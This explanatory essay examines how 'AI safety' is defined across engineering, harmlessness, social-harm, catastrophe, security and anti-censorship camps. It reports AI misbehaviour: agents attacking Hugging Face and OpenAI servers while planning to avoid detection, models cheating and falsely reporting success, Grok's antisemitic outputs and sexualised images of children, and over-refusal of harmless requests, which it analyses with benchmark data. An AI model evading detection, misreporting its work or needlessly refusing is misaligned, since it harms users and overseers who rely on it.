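# The disputed meaning of "AI safety": whether to keep, redefine or split the term

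## What is the argument over the words "AI safety"?

"AI safety" is the common name for efforts to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but people disagree about what, if anything, the phrase should mean. Researchers use it for an academic field, governments have put it in the titles of institutes and summits, and companies use it for the limits they build into chatbots. For some people, it means stopping a chatbot from giving offensive or dangerous answers. For others, it means preventing discrimination, guarding against terrorists and hostile states, or making sure that AI never causes human extinction. Some critics regard the phrase as a cover for censorship.

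On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told world leaders and technology executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His listeners understood him to be rejecting very different things.

### What Vance's listeners heard

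Vance used "safety" in more than one sense in his speech. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He advised politicians to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, because the rules may serve the company rather than the public. He agreed that the internet should be safe for children, but objected to governments keeping adults from opinions that officials consider misinformation. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black. He also promised to protect American AI and computer chips from theft and misuse, and said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

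The free-market R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, thought Vance was rejecting European regulation that is too cautious and restricts speech. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, thought he was dismissing ordinary consumer protection. In a statement included in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), she gave the example of AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a government service.

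Other listeners thought Vance was talking about extinction, and they disagreed about whether to be glad. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed what he saw as the end of official attention to a far-fetched danger. He still wanted governments to test AI models for bias and for their usefulness to people planning biological or cyber attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, was appalled and accused the United States of demanding that nobody discuss existential risk at all. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, came close to the opposite reading in *Emergency blog post*. He noticed that Vance had played down most other risks, and inferred that any safety rules Vance might accept would be light and aimed at the most extreme dangers.

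The transcript supports the R Street Institute's reading best, because Vance said outright that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Brundage admitted that he was reading between the lines. Vance never mentioned extinction or machines that escape human control, so people could only infer his views on them. The main clue was his remark that AI safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". That conference had dealt with extreme risks, and the phrase already had a long history.

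### Some terms from the field

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet. David Krueger's *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* describes how GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, would continue whatever pattern a user typed. Given a list that paired the English names of fruits with the French ones and ended on "apple", it would probably add "pomme". It did not follow instructions, and developers needed further training methods to turn such models into assistants. The same kind of training teaches models to refuse some requests, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb.

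A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Alignment, in what Krueger considers its original sense, means giving an AI system the goals people want it to have, so that they can safely leave decisions to it. This is separate from making the system more capable, because a system with the right goals can still fail through ignorance. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

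### Superintelligence, then accidents

Writers on the behaviour of intelligent machines once preferred other names, chiefly "machine ethics" and "friendly AI", although an engineering journal published an article on "safe AI" in 1995. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Roman Yampolskiy coined "AI safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "artificial intelligence safety engineering". This is not an independent account, since Yampolskiy co-wrote the paper, and the paper acknowledges that somebody may have used the phrase informally before him.

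Yampolskiy and Spellchecker worried mainly about superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any human. They reasoned that the damage from an ordinary AI failure is like that from a computer break-in, and people can recover from it, but a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no second chance. They also listed many smaller failures, including a fatal self-driving car crash, a chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter, and software that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. They treated these as warnings of worse to come, writing that once machines reach general intelligence, "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns".

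Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, also find that "AI safety" has referred to catastrophic risks for as long as the phrase has been in use. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces the underlying concern back further, to discussions of superintelligence in the mid-2000s. This history supports people who now want to reserve the term for catastrophe, though a term's early meaning isn't necessarily the right one.

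The meaning of "AI safety" soon widened, and at least one insider, Krueger, thinks this was deliberate. He works on existential risk and was a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he argues that the people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015 to make their subject respectable. The term also covered keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which nobody could dismiss as science fiction.

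His example of the broader approach is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and four colleagues. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design, and its main illustration is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it only for cleaning fast, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. It may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket while it is still learning, or carry habits that were harmless in an office into a factory where they are dangerous. If checking its judgement takes people too much time, it may throw away a phone that somebody wanted to keep.

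None of this requires superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative, though they expected the same technical problems to matter more as AI grew more capable. They also treated privacy, security and fairness as separate subjects that deserved support. Earlier that same year, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had insisted that a safety mechanism does not work at all if it cannot withstand malicious people. So by 2016 researchers already disagreed about whether security was part of safety.

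### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

Once "AI safety" had a wider meaning, it no longer identified the subject of the people who had wanted to widen it. Some of them turned to "alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from turning against humanity. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" in popularity and was more specific to existential risk.

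The meaning of "alignment" then widened too. GPT-3 had shown that a model could have an ability and still not use it as people wished, which made alignment a practical concern for companies selling products. Researchers with no interest in extinction began using the word to mean, roughly, getting language models to do what users ask. Meanwhile, "safety" moved back towards its older sense. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

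Others tried adding an adjective, using "existential safety" to counter the dilution of "safety". Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the British institute, accepted the title of AI safety researcher but not of AI existential safety researcher. The earlier terms "short-term safety" and "long-term safety" had grouped work on fairness with crash prevention, although different people did the two kinds of work. They also implied that any existential danger was far away.

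Krueger tells most of this from memory, and one conversation is weak evidence of how a whole profession talks. The thesis is better evidence, since he wrote it at the time. If he is right, a more exact word may not end the confusion, because "alignment" was more exact and lost its precision within a few years of becoming useful to a larger group.

### ChatGPT and the summits

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, millions of people began talking to a language model, and companies had to worry about what it told them. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from 2024, describes the patchy "guardrails" that companies added to reduce lies, bias and hate speech. An image generator that avoided showing only white professionals might also produce black founding fathers of the United States, the kind of error Vance ridiculed in Paris. Elon Musk and his allies argued that such measures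 censored the truth, and Musk said AI "should not be taught to lie". Axios observed that a person who fears censorship more than hate speech can call removing guardrails a form of safety.

The risk of human extinction from AI was in the news during the same months. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

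MacCarthy thinks governments chose the word "safety" because officials were embarrassed to endorse talk of extinction and afraid to dismiss it, and this "malleable" term could also cover cybersecurity and disinformation. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, does not discuss the choice of word but describes the Bletchley summit more favourably. It says the summit's explicit focus on advanced capabilities and extreme risks complemented the work on wider social questions already under way at the United Nations, the G20 and other forums. MacCarthy is not a neutral source, since he considers extinction a distraction. But both accounts agree that extreme risks were prominent at Bletchley, which explains why so many people in Paris thought Vance was referring to them.

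The scope grew again when the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which came out of the Bletchley process, included malicious uses such as cyberattack and disinformation. By then the French hosts had dropped "safety" from the title of the summit, though whether the summit had abandoned safety depends on how the word is defined. The NPR presenter who introduced Shivaram's *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (2025) said the meetings were becoming "less and less about safety". Yet more than 60 countries signed a declaration in Paris calling for AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*. The United States and Britain did not sign.

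### Extinction returns to public argument

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. His post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Pollsters were soon asking Americans whether AI threatened humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September. Two weeks later Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73%.

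In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, but they may not all want the same standards. Some probably had criminals in mind and others rogue machines. Respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. McQue's (2026) NPR guide to the dispute, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, published that month, presented it as a contest among many voices and ideologies, not between two sides.

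### Words, concepts and conceptions

Suppose some friends want to split a restaurant bill fairly. They share a concept of fairness, which is that nobody should pay more or less than they ought to. One thinks this calls for equal shares, another thinks each should pay for what they ordered, and a third thinks the best paid should pay most. These are three conceptions of fairness, or worked-out readings of the same concept, and the friends really disagree about them. The word "fair" can also mean a travelling show with rides and stalls, but someone who used it in that sense would be talking about a different subject.

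People who argue about "AI safety" may hold rival conceptions of one thing, or they may be using the same name for several concepts that have little else in common. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take the first view, and favour the conception under which research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

The philosopher W. B. Gallie used the term "essentially contested concept" for a value-laden concept whose proper use people dispute without end, with real reasons on each side. If AI safety is one of these, no definition will settle the dispute over its meaning.

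Conceptual engineering is the practice of assessing how well concepts and words serve a purpose, and improving, replacing or dropping those that serve it badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do this when they ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever people now mean by the phrase.

### Why a label can matter

What counts as "AI safety" affects who gets money and jobs. Grantmakers fund "AI safety" as a category. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field also influence whom researchers work with, what they read, and which of them politicians invite as experts. If research on bias does not count as AI safety, the people who do it may lose grants and invitations to advise politicians. Their argument draws on the general sociology of academic disciplines, and they describe the effect of a field's boundaries on actual harm as indirect.

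Engineers have a more immediate worry, that buyers will confuse two kinds of "safety". In defence and other safety-critical work, engineers assess whether a particular system is safe for a particular use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that AI companies are offering broad tests of a model's capabilities instead. A military buyer who accepts these tests as a safety assessment could put a targeting system into service without the checks it needs.

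The word also affects what officials may do, because a law or charter that makes an agency responsible for "safety" gives it authority over whatever the word covers. People judge the agency by its name, too. MacCarthy reports that the American and British AI safety institutes tested models for cyber and weapons risks, but many people suspected from the name that they were preoccupied with extinction. Britain renamed its institute within days of the Paris summit.

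The effect on votes is harder to establish. Krueger complains that the Trump administration and technology interests have tied "AI safety" to "wokeness", which gives them an easy way to dismiss widespread fears about unemployment and extinction. He doubts that the confusion has done great damage overall, and opinion polls give him some support. The attacks on the phrase do not seem to have made conservatives less worried that AI will end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American conservatives who were concerned about this was 45% in 2023 and 44% in 2026, while the share of liberals rose from 42% to 61%.

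## What do people mean by "AI safety"?

People use "AI safety" in at least six senses. These senses differ on what counts as harm, whom to protect and from whom, and how to tell whether the work has succeeded. The differences are easy to miss because the senses share many examples. For example, a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent is a safety failure under almost all of them.

### The engineering use

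Engineers have the most exact definition of AI safety. Ibrahim Habli, who studies safety-critical systems at the University of York, defines it in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) as "Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". His wording follows a formula from safety science, the discipline that deals with accidents in fields such as transport and nuclear power.

In this discipline, risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a car might misread a "slow down" sign in fog, engineers estimate how often this would hurt somebody and how badly. An accident that would kill ten people therefore carries the same risk as one that is ten times as likely and would kill one.

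Engineers can't decide from a risk estimate alone whether to put a car on the road. Almost nothing is free of risk, so a "safe" system is one whose remaining risk is acceptable. Habli asks who must find it acceptable, and what else they should take into account. Suppose a diagnostic program misses a few tumours that a doctor would have found, but lets a hospital examine twice as many patients. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they can't calculate how many missed tumours the extra examinations are worth, or whether it matters that the patients who are harmed are not the ones who benefit. Habli concludes that acceptability is a social matter, not a technical one, and that the people exposed to a risk, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. So even the engineers' sense of "AI safety" requires a value judgement.

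*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes a tradition with a narrower conception of harm, which counts only harm to human health, property and the environment. Harm to health includes death, burns, broken bones, severe psychological injury and mental overload, as when a pilot with a crowded cockpit display reacts too late. International standards for electronic safety systems and for cars use this conception, and manufacturers can often cite them as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

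Habli's own definition has no such list. He wants AI safety to cover discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy as well as crashes, while keeping the engineers' specialist methods for physical and psychological injury.

An engineer succeeds by making a convincing safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific setting. The idea began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago. Safety cases are hard to write for general-purpose AI models. Habli notes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a model's purpose, and that the organisations using a model often can't inspect it or its training data.

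### Harmless answers and a fair society

For a company that runs a chatbot, safety mostly concerns what the chatbot produces. OpenAI records a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests in a "system card", and xAI calls its equivalent a "model card", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Fearnley and Habli cite a 2024 proposal by Zeng and colleagues for tests covering offensive language, hate speech and sexual content. Such tests in effect define "safety" in the sense of harmlessness, because a model counts as safe if it does not produce the listed content.

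The lists can mix very different dangers. In 2024 Axios listed instructions for making biological weapons, which are dangerous because they are accurate, alongside mislabelled toxic mushrooms. The person harmed may be the user, a stranger or somebody the output depicts. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes a New York Times report on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The Canadian Center for Child Protection found that Grok had created dozens of sexualised images of children at users' request. In this sense of safety, developers succeed when a model refuses such requests and still answers harmless ones.

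The social-harm use covers harm to groups and institutions as much as to individuals. Fearnley and Habli quote the British government's AI Safety Institute, which, before it changed its name, included "influence on democracy, biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" among a system's "safety-relevant properties". They also quote the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which asked the government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition. Its list included car crashes, misuse, the erosion of democratic institutions by misinformation, and poor working conditions in the supply chain, which can hurt people before the AI is used.

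The danger here often comes from people using AI as they intended. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, whom Fearnley and Habli cite, argued in *Science* in 2023 that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain money and influence, which harms democracy, justice and basic rights. In their view, AI isn't safe until those dangers are addressed too. Success might mean that hiring software stops putting women at a disadvantage, or that voters can still trust what they read, neither of which a single test of a model could establish.

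### Runaway machines and hostile people

In the catastrophe use, "AI safety" means protecting everyone from AI systems themselves. The European Network for AI Safety, a consortium of researchers and policymakers, defines it as "the safeguarding of humanity from uncontrollable AI scenarios". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that if AIs did not want to obey humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Researchers who use the term this way study how to give machines the right goals, how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and how to detect deception. They would succeed if humans survived and stayed in control, but success may be hard to judge in advance because a machine that concealed its aims could look exactly like a safe one.

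The security use of "AI safety" is about harm from hostile people. Habli separates safety from security by intent. Engineers call it a safety accident if a car crashes because it misread a faded stop sign, and a security event if it crashes because somebody put stickers on the sign to fool it. Many people who talk about AI safety ignore this distinction. The British government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit listed misuse beside societal harms and loss of control, and the government's AI institute now has "security" in its name. In the security use, the public and the state need protection from terrorists, criminals and foreign powers. Success would mean preventing them from using a model for weapons or cyberattacks, stealing it or tampering with it.

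One incident can fit both descriptions. In September 2026 Musk told an audience that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had spent a week attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers. A security specialist might call this an intrusion, but Musk saw machines trying to escape their limits, because the agents' recorded reasoning included plans to avoid detection, according to the transcript published by Li Jia in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路* ("Musk proposes a new approach to AI safety").

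### Has the meaning crept?

Fearnley and Habli think "safety" came to cover so much through concept creep. The psychologist Nick Haslam described this process in 2016, arguing that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at somebody weaker. The word then spread vertically, to milder behaviour such as single or unintended acts, and horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as bullying online or among adults at work.

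To show that the same has happened to "safety", Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, which has a short list of harms. They give three reasons for this choice: many researchers already treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, industrial standards use that field's definition of safety, and people in the field broadly agree on what the word means.

Compared with its meaning in engineering, "safety" has expanded to cover other kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk. Engineers had sometimes considered injustice, but only as a peripheral concern. Fearnley and Habli regard existential risk as new in kind because it includes the loss of human autonomy and of the capacity to create value and meaning, as well as physical harm.

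"Safety" has also come to cover less severe harms, extending from trauma to anxiety, loneliness and low mood. Fearnley and Habli cite studies that link regular chatbot use to emotional distress and dependence, and researchers who want safety tests to cover users' emotional wellbeing. Much of this comes from concern for vulnerable people, since a conversation that wouldn't bother most users may seriously harm someone who is already depressed.

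Fearnley and Habli attribute the creep mainly to the technology. A nuclear plant is largely closed off from its surroundings, and engineers understand how it can fail. A chatbot will discuss almost anything with millions of people and adapt to each of them, so it can cause harms that older machines could not.

They list benefits and drawbacks of the change but decline to say whether it is good or bad overall. A broad idea of safety encourages people to examine a system's effects together, including how one risk makes another worse and what must be given up to reduce a risk. They also expect safety cases to improve, because developers will have to state which harms they mean and for whom they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

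Disagreement over what "AI safety" means causes problems, starting with quarrels among researchers. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American workplace-safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and find new work for people who lost their jobs. Other researchers object to the emphasis on existential risk, partly because they do not want to join the movements associated with it, such as effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

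Fearnley and Habli also see practical dangers in a broad definition of safety. If biased software is a problem for safety, ethics and governance, it may be unclear who has to fix it. Companies may also find it easier to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli warn that a term covering every problem would be useless in practice, though one limited to the old list would miss real harms.

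The claimed benefit to safety cases is doubtful. Developers have to specify which harm they mean because the word "safety" no longer makes it clear, so they are only restoring clarity that was lost. The evidence for creep is also incomplete. Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with recent statements about AI, but they do not measure how people's use of the phrase changed from year to year.

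A bigger problem with their claim of creep is that it starts from the engineering meaning of "AI safety", which may not have come first. Yampolskiy, who says he coined the phrase, was thinking mainly of superintelligence. Axios also traces it to researchers' fears of extinction, though only back to about 2014. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, most people who feared extinction at first called themselves "AI safety" advocates, and groups with smaller concerns then took over the name. If so, the term originally referred to extinction, and concerns such as biased software and hurt feelings were added later.

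This rival history isn't conclusive either. Yampolskiy's full phrase ended in "safety engineering", so he was borrowing from the engineers even while he worried about something they had never faced. Fearnley and Habli also explain in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. On that reading they are right, since "safety" now covers more in AI than it traditionally did in engineering. But they have not shown that people who feared extinction broadened the engineers' concept. Those people may have given an existing word a second use. Extinction also fits the engineers' list fairly easily, as it would be the worst possible harm to human health, though the list leaves out a future in which everyone lives but machines are in charge.

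### "Safety" as a name for censorship

Some critics, many of them on the American right, reject the phrase "AI safety" altogether because treating hateful or misleading speech as a safety problem makes controlling speech part of safety work.

An example is the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, published on 21 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The foundation is an American group that campaigns against what it calls the "censorship industry". It likens the AI safety field to "trust and safety", social-media companies' term for moderating what users post, and says people who once policed online discussion are now moving into AI. It argues that AI companies commission safety tests, the testers publicise alarming incidents, donors pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power. Whoever defines "safe", it says,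 can then influence what AI systems tell people and who may use them.

The foundation's main example is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to simply restoring or banning Donald Trump's account. For example, Facebook could delay his posts for seven days, or make readers watch instructional material and answer questions before seeing a post that broke the rules. In 2023 OpenAI appointed Ovadya to a committee advising on grants for experiments in public participation. The experiments were to cover questions such as how chatbots should handle public figures and disputed opinions.

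Ovadya's case does have a connection with speech, but the connection is much weaker for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The foundation also criticises METR because its chief executive has supported open borders and because it works with RAND, a research organisation with large federal funding. Neither fact shows that METR's tests restrict what anyone may say. Most of the foundation's evidence is about people's careers and funding, which could reveal a bias but can't settle whether the dangers those people describe exist.

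The British fact-checking charity Full Fact objects to loose use of the word "censorship". In *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech*, published in January 2026, it used the word for Iran's internet blackout after protests. It did not accept the word for British action against Grok, which had been producing sexualised fake images of people without their consent.

The worry about censorship does have some basis, however. The Oversight Board, to which Ovadya had written, later studied how language models treat political speech, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, they often cited legal risk or risk to the protester's safety, and did not praise the government. The board could not establish the cause, but a model can discourage dissent in the name of safety even if nobody designed it to. This is a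 problem particularly for the use of "AI safety" to mean harmlessness, and it doesn't weaken the concern that a model might help somebody make a weapon.

Some critics suspect that appeals to AI safety hide another motive, such as censorship or limiting competition. Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* calls AI safety "a smokescreen for political censorship". Legum, who writes a newsletter about the power of the very rich, also put "smokescreen" in his headline. He quotes the investor Roger McNamee, who suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want the government to ban cheaper open-source rivals "in the interest of safety".

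### Musk's claim that honesty is safety

Musk shares the dislike of censorship but wants to keep the word. He complains that companies teach AI to lie, which he thinks could also make it dangerous.

Musk set out this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that making an AI politically correct means programming it to say things it does not believe, or giving it principles that contradict each other, and that this way "you can make it go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from learning what it is. In Musk's telling, HAL concludes that it must deliver them dead.

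Musk also believes that an honest AI would protect people. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes earlier remarks in which he said he wanted a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI for the sake of safety. He told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. He is therefore concerned with the same harm as in the catastrophe use, but he adds a cause, forced dishonesty, and a remedy, truth-seeking AI.

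Patel replied that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while working for terrible governments. An AI, he said, could likewise be brilliant at science without caring about people. Patel accepted the point about HAL, but said most training has little to do with politics. Developers reward a model for solving problems, and it may learn to cheat and report success. Musk answered that "Reality is the best verifier", since a badly designed rocket will blow up. Patel pointed out that a model could be right about the physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk conceded that he was offering only probabilities, and said trying was better than not trying.

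Mowshowitz criticizes the argument in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He draws a different lesson from HAL, that a machine may give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. An AI whose goal was to learn where humanity was going could most easily do so by stopping it from going anywhere. Mowshowitz also argues that being more interesting than rocks is not enough to protect people, because the AI could fill the universe with things it found more interesting than them.

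Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, think the plan fails at an earlier step. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they reply that nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires, including a desire to seek truth. When xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode shows that permission to offend does not make a model truthful, but it does not refute Musk's warning about contradictory orders. That warning has much more support than his claim that a curious AI would spare humanity.

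By September 2026 Musk was relying on evidence other than political correctness. He first called Coxon's resignation a "psy op", then more or less agreed that AI had about a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction, as Legum reports. That month, at the All-In Summit, a technology and business conference, he based his case on the Hugging Face attack. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said. He proposed that leading companies test each other's models before release, arguing that no company should assess its own work. According to Li Jia's transcript, he cited Hollywood's ratings system as a precedent, saying film studios had set it up under the threat of government censorship. In the same week he called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate (Ruberry 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*).

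Critics question whether Musk means it. Axios reported that during his lawsuit against OpenAI in April, the company's lawyer implied that Musk's fears grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge. Mowshowitz writes that xAI's former safety team has left, and that Musk responded by calling safety teams powerless and saying that safety was everyone's job. These doubts are relevant to whether to trust Musk with AI, but his argument about honesty could be right whatever his motives are.

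The six uses compare as follows, with the two forms of the anti-censorship use on separate rows.

| Use | What "AI safety" means | Who uses it this way | What counts as harm | Whom it protects, and from whom or what | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | Safety engineers, standards bodies | Injury, damage to property or the environment | Users and bystanders, from accidents | A convincing safety case for a particular use |
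| Harmlessness | A model that does not produce harmful content | Chatbot companies, researchers who test models | Hate speech, sexual abuse images, dangerous advice | Users and other people, from a model's output | The model refuses harmful requests and answers the rest |
| Social-harm | Prevention of damage to rights, fairness and democracy | Some research institutes, scholars and officials | Discrimination, misinformation, poor working conditions | Groups and institutions, from powerful users of AI and from biased systems | Fair decisions and working democratic institutions |
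| Catastrophe | Keeping humanity safe from AI it can't control | Researchers and campaigners worried about extinction | Mass death, permanent loss of control | Humanity, from AI systems | Humans survive and stay in charge |
| Security | Protection against hostile use of AI | Governments, security specialists | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | The public and the state, from hostile people | Attackers can't exploit or steal the model |
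| Anti-censorship, rejecting the phrase | A cover for controlling speech | Foundation for Freedom Online, Dossier | Suppression of lawful opinions | Speakers and readers, from officials, companies and experts | Safety experts have no power over speech |
| Anti-censorship, claiming the phrase | An AI that seeks the truth and does not have to lie | Musk | Lies, and the catastrophe they might cause | Humanity, from an AI made to deceive | An honest AI that wants humanity to flourish |

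## Do the different goals really conflict?

Some of the goals behind these uses support each other. Keeping instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot's answers, for example, serves more than one of them. Other goals compete for money. A foundation that pays for research on runaway machines can't spend the same money on research into biased hiring software, although a richer foundation could fund both. Two goals strictly conflict when achieving one means failing at the other, however much money is available. People who say that "AI safety" stands for opposite things are claiming this strict kind of conflict, which is less common than the quarrels make it seem.

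### A student asks about a virus

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot how influenza gets into human cells and why some strains spread more easily than others, and the chatbot refuses to answer. The answer to the first question is in any textbook, but the answer to the second would also interest somebody who wanted to make a strain more contagious.

Caution about such questions has some basis. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which, in less than an hour, chatbots suggested possible pandemic viruses to students with no expertise, along with ways of making them. It also cites a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities.

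When safety means harmlessness, the refusal is safe because the chatbot produced nothing harmful, though a developer who also wants it to answer harmless questions will count the refusal as a mistake. The refusal is also safe when safety means security, because an attacker posing as a student would have learned nothing. When safety means preventing catastrophe, the refusal is safe if the fear is an engineered pandemic, but it makes no difference if the fear is that machines will escape human control.

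Engineers would judge the refusal by what the chatbot is for. A refusal injures nobody in a homework tool, but in a hospital laboratory it could delay a diagnosis. People who use "AI safety" to cover social harms would not object to a single refusal, but they would object to a pattern in which students at famous universities get answers and others don't. People who regard AI safety as censorship would see the refusal itself as the harm. By Musk's reasoning, the refusal would be unsafe only if the chatbot lied by pretending not to know.

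So the same act can count as safe under one use of "AI safety" and unsafe under another. The goals behind those uses are incompatible only if a chatbot must either refuse too much or reveal too much, and researchers have measured whether it must.

### Tests of over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. The first test devoted to it, XSTest, used 250 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, and showed that models often refused because of alarming words. OR-Bench then expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless requests, which suggested that developers could reduce over-refusal only by giving up some safety.

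A larger audit from May 2026 points the other way. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, collected more than seven million answers from 21 open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run. Two of the larger models also served as judges, sorting the answers into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. Four of the models had these results on OR-Bench:

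| Model | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

Safety does not seem to require over-refusal. The correlation between the models' rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers was −0.032, or practically zero. Qwen did well on both measures, and Airavata did badly on both.

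The comparison shows that some models are much better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It does not show that a developer can avoid the trade-off with any particular model. Making Qwen more cautious would probably still make it refuse some harmless requests that it now answers. The count of unsafe answers is less reliable than the count of refusals, because the two AI judges often disagreed about what was unsafe.

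Over-refusal can bring the harmlessness and social-harm uses of "AI safety" into conflict, because a safeguard against hate speech can block members of a group it should protect. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote, "I am proud to be Jewish", because responding might seem discriminatory. A related model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused about 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

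Weidener and colleagues tested requests closer to the student's. They asked 19 models for help designing proteins, using 141 prompts in sets of three. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They called this last group "dual-use", meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

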